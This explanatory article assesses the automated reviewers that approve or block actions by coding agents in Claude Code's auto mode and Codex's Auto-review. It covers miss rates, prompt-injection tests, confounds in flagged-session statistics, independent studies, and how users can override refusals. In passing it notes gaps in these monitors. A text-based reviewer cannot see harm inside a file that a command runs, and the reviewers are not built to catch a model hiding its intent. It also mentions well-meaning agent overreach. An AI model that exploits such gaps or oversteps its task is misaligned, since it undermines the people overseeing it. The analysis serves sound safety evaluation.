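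Across all the attacks, the share the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. Those figures include the attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the reviewer, so the result on unseen attacks is better evidence of real improvement. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. But malicious actions aren't necessarily harder to catch, since overreach by a well-meaning agent can look like sensible problem-solving.

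Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

The test is good evidence that the Claude models resisted these attacks, but auto mode's better result is weak evidence of how good Anthropic's reviewer is. In bypass mode, which has no reviewer, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost nothing left to catch. In Codex's Full Access mode, which also has no reviewer, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review and the sandbox together reduced that number by about 70%.

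### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's other main evidence is a comparison of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference held at every level of severity that Anthropic tested. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The two groups of sessions probably differed in other ways too, which makes the comparison weaker evidence for auto mode than it would be if they were otherwise alike.

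Some users choose manual approval because their work is risky. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who uses auto mode for most work but checks each action himself when a session involves production systems. A mistake in such a session is more likely to do serious harm, whoever reviews the actions. If many users do the same, manual approval will look worse than auto mode even if it works better.

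Comparing only flagged sessions could also create a difference where none exists. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 60 in each caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 950 manual sessions and 2,500 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode. The systems might flag more auto mode sessions if, for instance, they flagged any session in which the reviewer had blocked a dangerous action. Anthropic doesn't explain what triggers a flag or give the number of sessions in each mode.

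A randomised trial would avoid both problems. Anthropic could have assigned new users to one mode or the other when it changed the default, then compared harm across all their sessions.

### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as an opt-in research preview on the Team plan. In August, auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. Anthropic later extended the default to every plan for people working in a terminal or in VS Code, a popular code editor. In October, it announced that most Claude apps would also start new sessions in auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

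Some sessions still start in Manual mode. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the software on 12 November, lists these as runs that a script starts without a user present, programs built with Anthropic's developer kit, and sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law. OpenAI lists the user as the default reviewer in Codex and Auto-review as an option, but by April Auto-review accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app within OpenAI.

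Claude Code users who had picked a starting mode other than auto keep it, although the program may ask them once whether they want to switch. Users who had never picked a starting mode moved to auto mode with only a notice. Some of these users had probably been approving everything without reading it, and they are likely safer now. Others may have kept Manual mode because they read every prompt and had no reason to change it.

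Few people are likely to switch back, because auto mode annoys them less than the prompts did. Anthropic's choice therefore matters more than a carmaker's decision to turn on lane warnings by default, since drivers who dislike the warnings will soon turn them off.

### Is it better than the user it replaces?

The case for auto mode is strongest for people who were already avoiding prompts. For those who used bypass mode, a reviewer that misses 17% of overreach is much better than no reviewer. Auto mode also helps users who had saved very broad allow rules, because Claude Code sets those rules aside and the reviewer checks commands that would have run without a prompt in Manual mode.

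An automated reviewer also doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the reviewer's catch rate stayed flat as sessions got longer, while the testers' fell. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. This saves users time, but an agent heading in the wrong direction can also do more before anyone looks.

Anthropic wrote in the spring that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. A person would have to catch more than 83% of overreach to do better than that version. Perhaps few people could do that for long. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment refused only about 76% of unsafe actions, even with the clearest prompts. The cases were different, so this comparison is rough.

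Doing better than tired users is also a low standard. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He would rather run agents without access to data and tools that could do harm. Users can combine restricted access with automated review, and Codex does this by default when Auto-review is on. Claude Code's sandbox is optional, and users may have less reason to turn it on now that prompts no longer bother them.

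### Less favourable results from independent researchers

Anthropic and OpenAI produced or commissioned most of the evidence on their own reviewers. Both benefit if customers let agents work longer, and both decided which tests to publish. Willison wants more independent confirmation, particularly of the results on prompt injection.

The independent results so far are less favourable. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an early version of auto mode on 128 requests that were deliberately unclear about what the agent should change or how much damage it could do. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of these were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't send to the reviewer. The test was much harder than everyday work, so 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. But people often give agents vague instructions, and a second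 opinion would be most useful in those cases.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, ran auto mode on 682 programming tasks in which an agent could easily do harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks, compared with 19.7% when the agent ran without approval. Some of this small improvement may have come from other differences between the programs that ran the agent. The researchers used other companies' models as both agent and reviewer, so they tested the design of auto mode more than the product that Anthropic's customers use.

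Their explanation for the misses applies to any reviewer that judges a command by its text. Like a user reading a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, the reviewer can't see harm in the file that the command runs. Wu and colleagues built an alternative system that first runs each command in an isolated environment. The reviewer receives a short report of what changed, and the system undoes the changes if the reviewer rejects them. When they added this to Claude Code, the share of tasks with harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%, with the same agent and reviewer models.

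Running a command first and checking it afterwards works only if the system can undo the command's effects. It can restore a deleted file, but it can't recall an email or reverse a payment, so this approach helps least with irreversible actions, which most need a check.

### When a miss can't be undone

Even a low miss rate can let many dangerous actions through in a large organisation. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a month and one in every 1,000 is dangerous. If the reviewer misses 17% of those, about 170 will go through each month. Programmers could undo many of them from backups or earlier versions, but they couldn't undo the exposure of customers' personal data.

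Some of Anthropic's customers therefore don't leave everything to the reviewer. According to Vorwerck, engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, have settings that forbid the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, set up auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both approaches are sensible because they leave routine actions to the reviewer and those with lasting consequences to a fixed rule or a person.

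### The person who is rarely asked

A user who gets three prompts in 10,000 actions may not be ready to answer them. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, often runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. He once left an agent working from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. If an agent asked him about a deletion after several hours, he would first have to work out what it had been doing and why.

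Fewer prompts could also make people more careful. A request that follows several refusals is more likely to be dangerous than an ordinary one, and the user won't have just approved 50 harmless requests. Neither company reports how often users make the right decision on these requests, so it isn't clear whether any added attention makes up for the lost context.

Claude Code and Codex treat the user's approval differently. In Claude Code, approving the prompt after repeated refusals lets the action run and restarts auto mode, which gives an impatient user a good reason to say yes. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the request goes back to the reviewer, which takes the approval into account and can still refuse if the policy doesn't allow users to overrule it. Codex's approach protects better against careless approval, but it will frustrate users who know the reviewer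 is wrong.

Both companies say their reviewers can't guarantee safety. OpenAI's testers found that Auto-review approved some commands it shouldn't have. Trębacz and colleagues add that it isn't designed to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Anthropic's documentation tells users not to treat auto mode as a replacement for review on sensitive operations. But auto mode won't necessarily prompt them when such an operation begins, so they have to anticipate it and either save a rule that requires a prompt or switch to Manual mode.
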